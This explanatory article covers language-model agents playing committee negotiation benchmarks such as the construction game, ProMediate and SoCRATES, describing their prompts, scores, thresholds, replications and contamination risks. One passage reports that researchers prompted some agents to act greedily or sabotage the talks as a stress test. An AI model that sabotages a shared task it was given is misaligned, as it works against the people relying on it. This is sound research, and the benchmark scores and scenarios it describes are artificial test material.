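# Simulated Committee Negotiations Between Language-Model Agents

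## What a simulated committee negotiation is

A simulated committee negotiation is an experiment in which several copies of a language model play the members of a committee that has to settle a list of questions. Each copy reads a shared account of the dispute and its own private instructions. The copies take turns writing what their characters say until they agree or a stopping rule ends the talks. Some versions add a mediator, usually another language model, with no stake in the outcome. Since 2023, researchers have simulated negotiations over building projects, drug contracts, river water and civil disputes.

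*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) sets one of its simulated negotiations in a fictional hospital, the Williams Medical Center, which has paid $4 million to settle two lawsuits over prescriptions. Its board now wants a strong drug policy, and a committee of five parties has to agree on one. The committee must settle three questions, called issues, each with a short list of possible answers, called options. On consultation, the members can leave physicians free to prescribe without consulting anyone, or choose one of three increasingly strict rules. On costs, they can give the pharmacy no new posts, one or two. The last issue is who sets the criteria for judging the policy and who monitors the results, again with three options. A package is a complete deal, with one option chosen for every issue, so this committee has 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 packages to choose from.

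### Models, prompts and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. It has learned from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which, and it builds a reply by adding one likely piece of text after another. The text it starts from is the prompt. If the prompt describes a chief pharmacist in a meeting and ends with a request for the pharmacist's next remark, the model is likely to produce something a chief pharmacist might say.

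In these experiments, an agent is a language model that is given a role in its prompts and takes turns speaking with others. A party is an agent with its own interests in the negotiation, so a mediator is not a party. All five members of the drug committee can be the same model, called five times with different prompts. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the prompt for each turn must include everything that member is supposed to know.

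Most of these prompts have two parts. Every agent gets the same shared background, which describes the story, the members, the issues and the options. Each party also gets private instructions that set out its goal, preferences, limits and sometimes its manner. Every agent runs on the same model, so the pharmacist and the physician differ only in the text the researchers wrote for them.

### A negotiation small enough to check by hand

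Suppose that only two members of the drug committee, a physician and a pharmacist, negotiate over two issues with two options each. Consultation before prescribing an unfamiliar drug can be voluntary or mandatory, and the pharmacy can get two new posts or none. The physician mainly wants to keep consultation voluntary and would also rather not pay for the posts. The pharmacist badly wants the posts and mildly prefers mandatory consultation. In a made-up scoring of these preferences, each party gets 70 points for its preferred option on the issue it cares about most, 30 for its preferred option on the other issue, and 0 for the remaining options.

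| Package | Physician | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary consultation, no new posts | 70 + 30 = 100 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Voluntary consultation, two new posts | 70 + 0 = 70 | 0 + 70 = 70 |
| Mandatory consultation, no new posts | 0 + 30 = 30 | 30 + 0 = 30 |
| Mandatory consultation, two new posts | 0 + 0 = 0 | 30 + 70 = 100 |

If the talks fail, the hospital's board will write the policy itself, an outcome each party values at 50 points. In negotiation theory, this fallback is called the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Neither party has a reason to accept less than its fallback, so each sets its threshold, the lowest total it will accept, at 50. Only the second package meets both thresholds. The third also gives each party one issue, but it is the issue that party values less, so both end up worse off than with no deal. Neither party can see the other's column, so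 each has to work out from the conversation which issue matters more to the other.

If consultation had been the only issue, one of them would have lost. The second issue makes a trade possible, which is why teachers of negotiation introduce one. In *Introductory Negotiation Skills*, a course outline from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, students move from a one-issue sale of land to Redstone, a scored exercise with two issues between a developer and a neighborhood association.

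The numbers also determine whether agreement is possible. If the pharmacist's fallback and threshold rise to 80, no package satisfies both sides, and ending without a deal becomes the sensible result. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) used a construction game in which six parties bargain over five issues in a large building project. They changed the thresholds but kept the story the same, and the number of acceptable packages fell from 55 to 30 and then to 17, out of 720.

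An exercise that assigns points to options in this way is called a scorable game. Other simulations record preferences more loosely, such as that of Liu and colleagues, which stores a ranking of the options within each issue. A ranking alone can't distinguish the second and third packages in the table, because each gives both parties their first choice on one issue and their last on the other. The value of each issue has to come from another source, such as the wording of the instructions. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives each party weights over the issues that add up to 100.

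### One run, step by step

An ordinary computer program runs the meeting but does not negotiate. Abdelnabi and colleagues wrote out their procedure as an algorithm. In one version of their game, a company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone near Aberdeen and has to win over a ministry, the governor, a workers' union, an environmental group and the neighboring cities.

1. The program assembles an opening prompt for each of the six agents. It holds the shared background, that party's own scores and threshold, and the rules of the game, one of which forbids revealing scores.
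2. The company's agent opens with the package it would like best. The program then shuffles the six agents into a random order four times over, which makes 24 turns, four for each agent.
3. On each turn the program calls the model once. It sends the speaker's opening prompt, the six most recent public statements, the instructions for the turn and, from the second turn on, a plan that the same agent wrote the last time it spoke.
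4. The model returns a text in labeled parts. In the scratchpad the agent works through set steps such as adding up scores. Then come a public answer and, if the agent will speak again, a new plan. The program adds only the public answer to the transcript. No other agent ever receives the scratchpad or the plan.
5. After the 24th turn the company's agent proposes a final package. The program looks up its value to every party and records a success if it meets the thresholds of at least five of the six, including the company and the ministry that funds the project.

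A run therefore takes 26 calls to the model, counting the opening and the final proposal. Each agent sees only the six most recent statements, plus anything older that it wrote into its plan. The other five agents never vote on the final package. The researchers count it as an agreement if it passes a test against scores they hold, regardless of what the agents have just told one another.

Other designs vary this loop. In the hospital drug committee, every party writes private thoughts at every turn. A separate step then scores each party's motivation to speak, and the party with the highest score speaks next, unless the mediator has already decided to step in. Yun and colleagues use a fixed rotation, in which the speaker writes one private thought with each utterance. Their negotiations end when every party signals consensus, when one walks out, or after 100 turns.

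*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentMediation, a system that follows a more formal sequence. Its mediator hears opening statements, drafts a proposal from the facts of the case, and leads up to five rounds of bargaining over it. The mediator then writes a final solution. Unlike the agents in the construction game, the parties can respond, and each marks the solution as accepted, uncertain or rejected.

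### From the classroom to the prompt

Negotiation teachers devised simulated committee negotiations for people, decades before language models could take part in them. In *Scorable Games* (1985), Lawrence Susskind, a planning professor at MIT, described Harborco, an exercise in which six players bargain over a deepwater port. He wanted students to discover that proposals succeed when they take account of what the other parties need. Harborco has 55 possible packages that meet the minimum conditions for approval, and only 9 of those satisfy all six parties.

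The construction game is adapted from a teaching exercise by Susskind and closely resembles Harborco. MIT OpenCourseWare's *HARBORCO* lists the issues: the industries allowed near the port, environmental damage, hiring preferences for union labor, federal money, and compensation for other ports. Eventix and its opponents discuss where the facilities go, environmental impact, union hiring, a government grant, and compensation for neighboring cities. The port's developer must win over four of the five other parties, so a deal needs five of the six parties, as in the construction game. Both games have 55 acceptable packages, although in the construction game 12 of them satisfy everyone.

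The split between shared and private prompts also comes from the classroom. On his blog, The Consensus Building Approach (2012), Susskind explains that a role-play exercise has General Instructions for everyone and Confidential Instructions for each player. The confidential instructions restrict players far more than a business-school case does, because they limit what a player may advocate or accept. An instructor can therefore be sure that a particular problem will come up. Researchers want the same control. Harvard's Program on Negotiation distributes more than 100 such exercises in a form that converts easily into prompts, and Liu and colleagues took all six of their scenarios from this collection. The Williams Medical Center is very probably based on a five-party exercise in the program's catalogue, by Eileen Babbitt and Susskind, about the prescription policy of a large teaching hospital.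 Another of the six, in which a health insurer called Hopkins HMO buys an antidepressant, appears in the program's *High Stakes Negotiations in the Healthcare Industry* as a three-hour exercise for three people.

The conversion from Harborco to the construction game left some things out. Students playing Harborco can meet privately in twos and threes to make side deals, and practicing this is one of the game's purposes. In the construction game, every public answer goes to everyone, and Abdelnabi and colleagues leave private communication to later work. A program replaces the human game manager who answers questions and calls votes. Harborco also teaches players that a meeting of this size needs a neutral person to manage the process, which is roughly the job that later simulations give to an AI mediator.

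Researchers used scored negotiations long before language models played them. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa ran a negotiation laboratory with students and wrote about quantifying outcomes in 1982. In the Program on Negotiation's *The Value of Using Scorable Simulations in Negotiation Training*, the Harvard professor James Sebenius explains that experimenters have to tie things down, then "vary something and see what happens." His colleague Kessely Hong warns in the same discussion that students who know what is scored may neglect trust, respect and the relationship, which carry no points. Susskind had already pointed out a related weakness, that players of a scorable game want the credit for reaching a deal, whereas real negotiators have a strong motive to get as much as they can for themselves. An agent instructed in its prompt that almost any deal beats no deal has the same bias toward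 agreement.

### Three questions for one set-up

Suppose the simulated drug committee settles on mandatory consultation and two new pharmacy posts. A researcher could conclude that the model negotiates competently or, if a mediator was present, that the mediator helped. A hospital manager might take the result as a forecast of what a real committee would do. These three interpretations of the same transcript need very different evidence to support them.

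Abdelnabi and colleagues used the construction game to test how well models negotiate. They put GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and several open models (from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral families) into the same roles and compared the packages the models proposed. They also told some agents to be greedy or to sabotage the talks, to see how one bad participant affects the rest. The parties don't need to resemble people for this purpose, as long as the task is well defined and the scores measure what they should. The results go out of date, though, and much stronger models have long since replaced GPT-4.

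ProMediate and SoCRATES use simulated parties to test mediators. In ProMediate, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 play every party and compared talks without a mediator to talks mediated by o4-mini, GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. In SoCRATES (June 2026), Yun and colleagues tested eight mediators, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on parties played by DeepSeek-V3.2. They built 40 scenarios from real disputes and kept a scenario only if the parties had failed to agree in three trial runs without help. Such comparisons can show that a mediator influences simulated parties, but not whether it would influence human ones, because they don't test how closely the simulated parties resemble people.

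The most demanding use treats the simulated parties as stand-ins for people. Chen and colleagues simulated legal mediation because real sessions are confidential and researchers can seldom change one factor while holding the others constant. They took 330 civil disputes, each with two to six parties, from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. They generated more than 14,000 mediations, with DeepSeek-V3 as the default model, and varied how the parties behaved and what had caused the dispute. They then compared the patterns with social science theories.

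Companies have a practical interest in the same idea. In *Developing a Large Language Model-Based Simulation for P&T Committees*, a May 2025 conference abstract from the drug distributor Cencora, Williams, Trueheart and colleagues complain that hospital drug committees' decisions are hard to predict. They had GPT-4o play committee members with different expertise, temperaments and attitudes to the pharmaceutical industry, who deliberated and then voted. The abstract describes the discussions as realistic but reports no comparison of the simulated votes with any actual committee's decisions.

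## The shared background, the issues and the options

The shared background lists the issues and the options for each, so it determines how many packages are possible. Together with the parties' thresholds, it also determines how hard it is to find a package that enough parties can accept.

### The drug committee's background prompt

Liu and colleagues use one template for all six ProMediate scenarios. It has four headings, each with a blank that the program fills in to suit the scenario, and it ends with an instruction on style. Every party and the mediator get the finished text.

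The first heading introduces the scenario and explains the hospital's two lawsuits. The first cost $1.5 million and concerned a man paralyzed by the side effects of a drug that his physician had prescribed without proper warning. The drug was not on the hospital's formulary, its list of approved medicines, but the pharmacy and therapeutics committee, the same body that is now negotiating, had given the physician its approval. The second cost $2.5 million and followed the death of a young mother who had received an experimental drug.

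The second heading describes the five members. In the Program on Negotiation catalogue, the exercise that probably served as the model has a cast of pharmacists, physicians, nurses and administrators. The last two headings list the issues and their options. The staffing issue offers no, one or two new pharmacy posts, and the other two issues have these options:

- **Consultation procedures:** no consultation, as at present; voluntary consultation; mandatory consultation for prescriptions outside a physician's specialty, with discretion over borderline drugs; or mandatory consultation in both cases.
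- **Policy evaluation:** physicians set the criteria and monitor the results; physicians set the criteria and the committee monitors; or the committee does both.

None of the three issues covers whether the committee approves unlisted drugs too easily, a question the first lawsuit might raise because the physician had the committee's own approval. An agent can still bring it up, but ProMediate tracks agreement issue by issue, so it would not record a deal on that question.

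The closing instruction is for agents to "output speech like human, instead of directly outputting the opinions." This affects measurement, because an agent that follows it won't announce that it supports option (b). It may say that it could live with consultations as long as the physician starts them, and that statement then has to be matched to an option. ProMediate uses a model judge for this.

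### The same part of the construction game

The prompts in the construction game contain much less narrative. They introduce Eventix's plan for a coastal sports zone in one sentence, then name the parties and list the five issues with their options. Each option has a code, from A1 for a government grant of £2 billion to E4 for no union preference in hiring. Abdelnabi and colleagues tell the agents to put these codes between fixed markers whenever they propose a package, so the program can read a proposal without interpreting the agents' wording.

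The shared background also includes part of the instruction to cooperate. It describes every party as an expert negotiator who listens, adapts flexibly and finds common ground. The published prompts for greedy and sabotaging agents call them experts too, but leave out the words about adapting and common ground.

The shared text is not always identical for every agent. ProMediate sends the same block to all agents, whereas the construction game has a separate prompt for each party, with the words "represented by you" after that party's name. The governor's published prompt mistakenly adds those words after the neighboring cities too, under the compensation issue. The agent playing the governor is therefore told that it also represents the cities asking for money, though its private scores give it the most points for paying them nothing. The mistake may have had little effect, but it would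 not show up in success rates.

Yun and colleagues put more into the shared background in SoCRATES, including the parties' past dealings, their earlier commitments and their posture toward the conflict, such as competing or avoiding. The mediator reads all of this. ProMediate puts the parties' posture in the prompts that generate their thoughts, not in the shared text. A mediator that handles competitive parties well in SoCRATES has therefore had information that ProMediate's shared text doesn't provide. Yun and colleagues also test the effect of length by having a model expand the history to five times its usual size in one condition.

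### Counting the packages

The same multiplication gives the number of packages in the other scenarios. The drug committee's 36 is the smallest total in ProMediate, and the construction game has 20 times as many.

| Scenario | Parties | Options per issue | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital drug policy (Williams Medical Center) | 5 | 4 × 3 × 3 | 36 |
| Sharing river water in a drought | 6 | 4 × 4 × 3 | 48 |
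| Company-wide accounting system | 4 | 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 | 108 |
| Antidepressant contract (Hopkins HMO) | 3 | 2 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 2 | 180 |
| Hospital management reform | 5 | 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 | 192 |
| Aircraft engine contract | 6 | 5 × 3 × 4 × 4 | 240 |
| Construction game | 6 | 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 4 | 720 |

Multiplying the options treats the issues as independent, which they often are not. One of the drug committee's 36 packages combines the strictest consultation rule with no new pharmacy posts, although the consultations would take staff time. In the engine contract, an airline and a manufacturer renegotiate a set of free upgrades. The count includes both a full upgrade kit valued at $80 million and a kit with only two of its parts valued at $150 million, though nobody would take both seriously. A sensible negotiator would consider fewer packages than the multiplication gives, and only someone who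 understands the business can say how many fewer.

A computer with all the scores could check the construction game's 720 packages instantly, but the agents have to search without seeing one another's scores. The difficulty therefore depends less on the total number of packages than on how many would satisfy enough parties. In this game 55 would, or about one in 13.

### Making the game harder

Abdelnabi and colleagues raised the parties' thresholds twice to shrink this acceptable set. They ran each version with GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, in every role. The results are dated, but they show how the adjustment works.

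| Packages acceptable to at least five parties | Packages acceptable to all six | Runs that ended on an acceptable package | Runs that ended on a unanimous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 12 | 81% | 33% |
| 30 | 4 | 65% | 25% |
| 17 | 2 | 30% | 5% |

With 20 runs per setting, the first drop amounts to about three runs and could be chance. The fall from 81 to 30 percent is too large for that. Even in the hardest setting, GPT-4 did far better than a random draw, which would hit one of the 17 packages about once in 42 tries. In 70 percent of the runs in that setting, the company's agent proposed an acceptable package at some point, but in more than half of those it ended on something else. It could not see the other parties' thresholds, so it could not be sure that the earlier package was acceptable.

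These counts may slightly understate how many packages passed the scoring. In *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and found that the original evaluation script lowered the company's threshold by 10 points in every run, although the prompts promise the company a 10-point bonus only for a unanimous deal.

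Removing parties makes the game easier. With three parties, 90 percent of GPT-4's runs ended in a deal that satisfied everyone. The figure fell to 81 percent with four, 66 with five and 33 with six. Larger meetings may be harder to manage, and removing a party also removes its threshold, so more packages satisfy everyone who remains. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The size of the acceptable set also doesn't determine how hard a game is. Abdelnabi and colleagues added three new games with 57 acceptable packages each, nearly the same number as in the original. GPT-4 succeeded in 65, 70 and 86 percent of runs. Their explanation is that in the first two games almost every party cares about almost every issue. Two packages worth the same to the agent proposing them can then have very different numbers of supporters, so swapping one for the other is risky. In the third game more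 of the scores are zero, so an agent can give way on many issues without hurting anyone.

That account fits GPT-4 but not all other models. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran Mistral-Small, an open model with 22 billion parameters, on the third game, it ended on an acceptable package in none of 20 runs, compared with 80 percent of runs on the original game. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B both did worst on the second game, while GPT-4 did worst on the first. Raising the thresholds can make a given game harder for every model, but how different games rank by difficulty depends on which model is playing.

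Harder settings are needed. In the replication, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, which fits on a single graphics card, ended on an acceptable package in 95 percent of runs of the original game and on a unanimous one in 55 percent. With 55 acceptable packages, the game is now too easy to measure much about the best models of 2026, except perhaps how often they reach unanimity.

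### Where the scenarios come from

Teaching exercises are the oldest source. Susskind writes on The Consensus Building Approach that his are based on real cases, and the materials Liu and colleagues chose normally take students two or three hours. Exercise designers have already done the difficult work of giving each party a reason to disagree while leaving room for a deal. But a collection of about 100 exercises, though large for teaching, is small for a benchmark, and somebody still has to turn each one into prompts by hand.

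**Games written by a language model** could provide as many scenarios as researchers want. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot for games with six parties and five issues, without showing it their original game. They specified two issues with three options, two with four and one with five, so each game again has 720 packages. In one of the resulting games, a small island nation wants to build an airport and needs a loan from a development bank. The researchers then checked the stories for consistency and assigned the scores themselves, aiming for about 55 acceptable packages.

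Carrasco Pollo and colleagues noticed that all five games in the original collection were about construction projects. To test how varied such plots are, they sent the same request to GPT-4 ten more times, and all ten new games were about construction projects too. They attributed this to the wording of the request, which outlines the original game without including it. In the request, one player "is proposing a project", and the issues involve the project's resources and its impact on stakeholders. The suggested parties include one that manages the resources, one that benefits and one that stands to lose.

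The replication's revised request omits the words "project" and "resources" and refers to a first proposal and parties with competing interests. The resulting scenarios included a dispute over next year's military budget and another over how to divide floor space and catering at a conference. The method can therefore produce settings other than a building site, but it is unclear which change was responsible, because the revision also removed the suggested roles. The replication gives examples but no count, so it is also unclear how often the new wording still leads to a building site.

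The five original games are less independent than they look, because in each one a developer wants to build something, a funder can veto it and the neighbors object. A model that does well on all five has shown that it can handle this kind of dispute. That does not show that it would do as well on the drug committee, where nobody is building anything and all the members belong to one hospital.

**Web research** starts from actual conflicts. For SoCRATES, Yun and colleagues had an AI research agent, o4-mini-deep-research, search for eight kinds of dispute, including healthcare, environmental, legal and international ones. The agent reported the parties, the contested questions and the history of each conflict it found. GPT-5.4 then rewrote each report as a scenario with a background, issues, options, positions and weights. The conflicts are real, but GPT-5.4 has to supply the weights itself,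 because news reports don't include figures such as a union's 60 points for wages and 40 for pensions.

The filter then removed every scenario that the parties settled in any of three runs without a mediator. This is sensible, because a mediator deserves no credit for settling a dispute that the parties would have settled anyway. The search agent looked for replacements until each of the eight areas had five scenarios.

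However, the filter selects disputes that are hard for DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that plays the parties, and these may not be the ones that are hard for people. An impasse can mean that a party walked out or that the agents were still talking after 100 turns. The second outcome may reflect the model's habits more than the conflict. Three failures also don't show whether a dispute is hard or impossible to resolve. In a scored game with thresholds, by contrast, a researcher can count the acceptable packages and make sure there is at least one.

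A dispute can also pass the filter by luck. Suppose the agents would settle a certain dispute without help in one run out of five. The chance of three failures in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, so the dispute would pass the filter about half the time. It might then settle on a fourth attempt even without a mediator. Yun and colleagues describe the simulation they use for filtering as the baseline for their later conditions. If they compare mediated talks with the same runs that had to fail for the scenario to qualify, some of the measured gain is due to chance. Using new runs without a mediator, made after the selection, as the baseline would remove the problem.

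**Court records** are the fourth source. China's Supreme People's Court compiled the database behind AgentMediation over ten months. For each case, it contains a title, keywords, a summary, how the dispute was resolved and the relevant laws. It omits what people said in mediation, to protect their privacy. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o sort this material into the parts a simulation needs, and people checked the results. The summaries that serve as shared background are short, averaging 160 Chinese characters.

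Unlike the others, these scenarios don't give the mediator a list of issues or options. The mediator has to identify the issues unaided, and the researchers grade it against the points of contention that GPT-4o extracted from each case. The mediator then drafts a solution, and the parties can agree, object or suggest something else. Instead of investigating, the mediator receives a list of facts, on average just under five per case. GPT-4o took these facts from the account of how the dispute was resolved, so they probably lean toward the ones that mattered in the end, which a real mediator would have to work out.

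Chen and colleagues and Yun and colleagues also draw their disputes from opposite ends of the range. Each entry in the court's database reports a resolution, so presumably somebody settled these disputes. SoCRATES keeps only disputes that its simulated parties could not settle. Success rates from the two therefore can't be compared, even if the same model mediates in both.

### Whether the models already know the exercises

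A language model's training data may include the exercise it is playing. According to Susskind's blog, anyone can download free inspection copies of the Harvard exercises and their teaching notes. The Program on Negotiation's *Prof. Susskind’s Top 5 Environmental Negotiation Teaching Materials* lists Harborco, the classroom exercise behind the construction game, among the free reports. MIT OpenCourseWare publishes Harborco's parties, issues and main lessons, but not the scores. Among the benchmarks, Liu and colleagues describe their full set of negotiation materials as open-source, and Abdelnabi and colleagues promised to release their games and transcripts, so the training data of later models may include the prompts themselves.

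None of this proves that a given model has learned a given exercise, and GPT-3.5's 20 percent on the construction game suggests that exposure alone isn't enough to win it. But the advantage could be considerable. An agent that recalled Harborco's role sheets would have a good idea of what each opponent wants before anyone spoke. Harborco and the construction game have the same number of acceptable packages, which suggests that their scores are closely related too. The teaching notes would also help, by explaining which strategies tend to work.

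Abdelnabi and colleagues ran one relevant check. GPT-4 rewrote the original game with new names but kept the relationships and scores the same. The developer SportCo became Eventix, a harbor park in England became a coastal zone in Aberdeen, dolphins and sea lions became seals and whales, and dollars became pounds. The issues were also reordered. GPT-4's success rate rose from 81 to 86 percent of runs, although unanimous deals fell from 33 to 24 percent. In the replication, GPT-4o mini stayed at 55 percent and Qwen2.5-72B rose from 85 to 95, while Mistral-Small fell from 80 to 60. With 20 runs each, differences of this size could be chance.

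So the results don't seem to depend heavily on particular names, but they don't test for memory of Harborco. SportCo's harbor park was adapted from Harborco's port, and the Aberdeen version was adapted from SportCo's park. In all three, a developer faces environmentalists, a union, a governor or mayor, a government department and competing places in the same region. A model that had learned this plot would benefit equally from both versions of the construction game, so its scores would not change between them.

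A better test would keep the familiar story and change who wants what. If the environmental group cared mostly about the size of the grant and the union about seals, an agent relying on memory would make the wrong offers, at least at first. But an agent relying on common sense about environmental groups would do the same, so a drop in success would not identify the cause. Fresh scenarios are safer in this respect. Those drawn from web research can still overlap with training data, since the conflicts were public, but the invented weights can't have been in the sources.

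### An option that is not on the list

Suppose the drug committee is stuck between voluntary and mandatory consultation, and the nurse proposes a compromise in which consultation is mandatory for six months and the committee then reviews the results and decides again. Real committees often do this, but it is not one of the four listed options.

Liu and colleagues first tried to measure agreement with a grid for each party and issue, whose cells held numbers from 0 to 1 for how strongly the party preferred one option to another. A value of 0.7 meant a fairly clear preference and 0.5 meant indifference. The simulated parties kept introducing new or intermediate options, which had no row in the grid, and small changes of mind were hard to quantify. The method showed no clear trend. The researchers replaced it with a model judge that describes each party's position in ordinary words and rates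 how compatible the positions are.

The judge can handle the six-month trial. If all five members support it, the consensus score can rise, as it should. But the 36 packages are no longer a complete list of outcomes, and the private instructions don't specify how much each member values the trial. The physician's instructions, for example, rank the listed options and rule out the strictest, but they don't say whether six months of a disliked rule is better or worse than one of those options. The model has to make up that preference, which may differ in the next run.

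In the construction game, if the company and the ministry settled on a grant of £1.75 billion, halfway between the two highest options, there would be no code for it. A researcher could give each party the average of its scores for the neighboring options. That works for sums of money, but not for the drug committee's third issue, where joint monitoring by physicians and the committee might please everyone or no one. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the original program used a cruder method. When it couldn't read the company's final proposal, it used the last one it could read, so a run could count as a success because of a package the company had since abandoned. They corrected this in their version.

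How much the restriction matters depends on the simulation's purpose. A closed list is useful for testing how well models search and trade, since an agent that invents options is avoiding the task. It is a drawback for testing mediators. ProMediate's general mediator prompt calls for creative solutions when the parties seem stuck, but with a closed list a mediator can only combine existing options. The restriction matters most for forecasting what a real drug committee will decide, because the six-month trial may be the most likely outcome and is not among the 36 packages the simulation can return.

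## Participant prompts: preferences, limits and manner

Researchers have written the preferences in a party's private instructions as rankings, points or weights. The form determines what anyone can calculate from the preferences.

### Ranked options

Liu and colleagues publish the private instructions for the physician agent on the drug committee. They open with a personal background, a role and a main goal, followed by a ranking for each issue. On consultation, the physician's first choice is the status quo of no consultation, and the second is voluntary consultation initiated by the physician. The third entry is a complaint that mandatory consultation insults doctors and infringes on their autonomy. The next entry, labelled "unacceptable", is the strictest option, mandatory consultation both outside the physician's specialty and for borderline drugs. The instructions end with optional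 strategy notes, which suggest defending the status quo and, if necessary, retreating to voluntary consultation or to the milder of the two mandatory rules.

The third entry never names an option. Only the strategy notes show that the physician could accept the milder mandatory rule. An agent that took the complaint at face value might refuse both mandatory rules.

The "unacceptable" line rules out the 9 packages that contain the strictest rule and leaves 27 of the 36. If every member had such lines, a researcher could list the packages that nobody has ruled out. Rankings also show which of two packages a party prefers when one is at least as good on every issue and better on at least one. For a party that ranks all the options on all three issues, this covers 324 of the 630 pairs of packages. The other 306 pairs involve a gain on one issue and a loss on another, and rankings don't show whether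 the gain outweighs the loss.

### Points and a threshold

In the construction game, Abdelnabi and colleagues give each party secret points for every option. As in the two-issue example, a package's score for a party is a sum:

Score of the package = points for A + points for B + points for C + points for D + points for E

Each party's best possible package is worth 100 to it. The table shows each party's threshold and the most it can get from each issue.

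| Party | Grant | Location | Environment | Compensation | Union hiring | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventix, the company | 35 | 14 | 11 | 23 | 17 | 55 |
| Ministry | 40 | 11 | 25 | 15 | 9 | 65 |
| Neighboring cities | 18 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 12 | 31 |
| Green Alliance | 0 | 45 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Governor | 40 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 24 | 30 |
| Workers' union | 30 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 42 | 50 |

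Each set of points comes with a written reason, which the agent can use in public without revealing a number. The ministry, for instance, wants to pay as little as it can but secretly hopes to keep a say in the project. It therefore gets 40 points for the smallest grant, £1 billion, and none for paying nothing. The prompt also includes hints about the other parties, for example that the Green Alliance will value environmental improvements most.

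One package of moderate options consists of a grant of £1.5 billion, a mix of onshore and offshore buildings, precautions to protect the seals and whales, £200 million in compensation, and two union jobs for every other job. The company gets 29 + 8 + 7 + 10 + 5 = 59 points, which is above its threshold. The ministry gets 74, the cities 50, the governor 68 and the union 81. The Green Alliance gets 47 and falls three points short, but the package still passes with the other five. If the company improves the environment instead of just protecting it, and pays the cities £100 million less, all six parties reach their thresholds.

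Checking every package in this way also shows which parties an acceptable deal can leave out. Of the 55 acceptable packages, 20 leave out only the Green Alliance, 15 leave out only the union and 8 leave out only the cities. The other 12 satisfy everyone. The governor's threshold is so low that all 55 meet it. A researcher can therefore tell before the talks start which parties the others can most easily do without.

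Points also let researchers check an agent's proposals turn by turn. Abdelnabi and colleagues track each proposal's value to the agent making it and its average value across all six parties. They also count how often an agent proposes a package worth less than its own threshold.

### Weights over issues

Yun and colleagues give each party in SoCRATES an objective, a fallback, a weight for each issue, and a sentence or two on what it wants from that issue. GPT-5.4 sets the weights by dividing 100 points among the issues, with instructions not to divide them evenly. The researchers prompt each party to push harder on issues with high weights, to be flexible on the rest, and not to state its priorities outright.

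A single formula connects the three forms. A party's score for a package on the drug committee is

Score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

Here w is the weight of an issue, and v is a number from 0 to 1 for how much the party likes the chosen option on that issue. The points for an option are the product of w and v. For the Green Alliance, protecting the wildlife is worth 25 out of a possible 55 points, so v is about 0.45. SoCRATES gives w as a number but describes v only in words. A ranking gives only the order of the v's, without w.

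A researcher can use the weights alone to find promising trades between parties that care about different issues, but not to work out how good a middle option is. SoCRATES also describes the fallback in words instead of setting a numerical threshold, so nobody can count the acceptable packages.

### The drug committee with invented points

Suppose three of the committee's five members have the points and thresholds below, and a policy needs the support of all three. The numbers are made up, but the physician's order of preference on consultation matches the ranking in ProMediate.

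| Option | Physician | Pharmacist | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consultation | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Voluntary consultation | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Mandatory, with discretion over borderline drugs | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| Mandatory in both cases | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| No new pharmacy posts | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| One new post | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Two new posts | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Physicians set criteria and monitor | 40 | 0 | 0 |
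| Physicians set criteria, committee monitors | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| Committee sets criteria and monitors | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| **Threshold** | **55** | **50** | **60** |

Taking the consultation options one at a time makes the search short:

1. **Mandatory in both cases** gives the physician nothing, and the other two issues are worth at most 50. The threshold of 55 therefore has the same effect as ProMediate's "unacceptable" line.
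2. **No consultation** gives the administrator nothing. The administrator reaches 60 only with no new posts and full committee control of evaluation, which leaves the pharmacist with 20.
3. **Voluntary consultation** passes in one combination. The administrator needs the committee to do at least the monitoring, the physician won't let it set the criteria as well, and the pharmacist then needs a new post. The administrator won't pay for two.
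4. **Mandatory with discretion** also passes in one combination. The physician accepts it only if physicians keep full control of evaluation. The pharmacist then needs at least one post, and the administrator allows at most one.

Two of the 36 packages pass.

| Package | Physician | Pharmacist | Administrator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary consultation, one post, committee monitors | 70 | 50 | 65 | 185 |
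| Mandatory with discretion, one post, physicians control evaluation | 60 | 55 | 60 | 175 |

The first package has the higher total, but the second gives the worst-off participant a higher score. In their replication of the construction game, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues calculate the total, the lowest score and the product of all the scores, which is higher for a given total when the scores are more even. The first package also has the higher product.

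The result is sensitive to small changes in the thresholds. Raising the pharmacist's threshold by one point leaves only the mandatory rule, while raising the administrator's by one point instead leaves only the voluntary one. Anyone who invents points for a real committee is therefore making much of its decision.

The other two forms, rankings and weights, would have given less information. Rankings can't determine which of the two packages any of the three members prefers, because each member gains on one issue and loses on another. Weights require an assumption about the value of the middle options. A natural assumption is equal steps between options, which would make voluntary consultation worth two thirds of the physician's 50 points instead of 40. If every issue used equal steps and the weights and thresholds stayed the same, none of the 36 packages would pass.

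### Instructions about manner

The private instructions also describe a party's manner, which is how it argues, concedes or reacts. A preference determines which of two packages the party would rather have, and a limit determines which it must refuse. One way to distinguish manner from the other two is to ask whether the instruction could change the party's yes-or-no answer to a finished package. If it could, it is a preference or a limit, whatever the prompt calls it.

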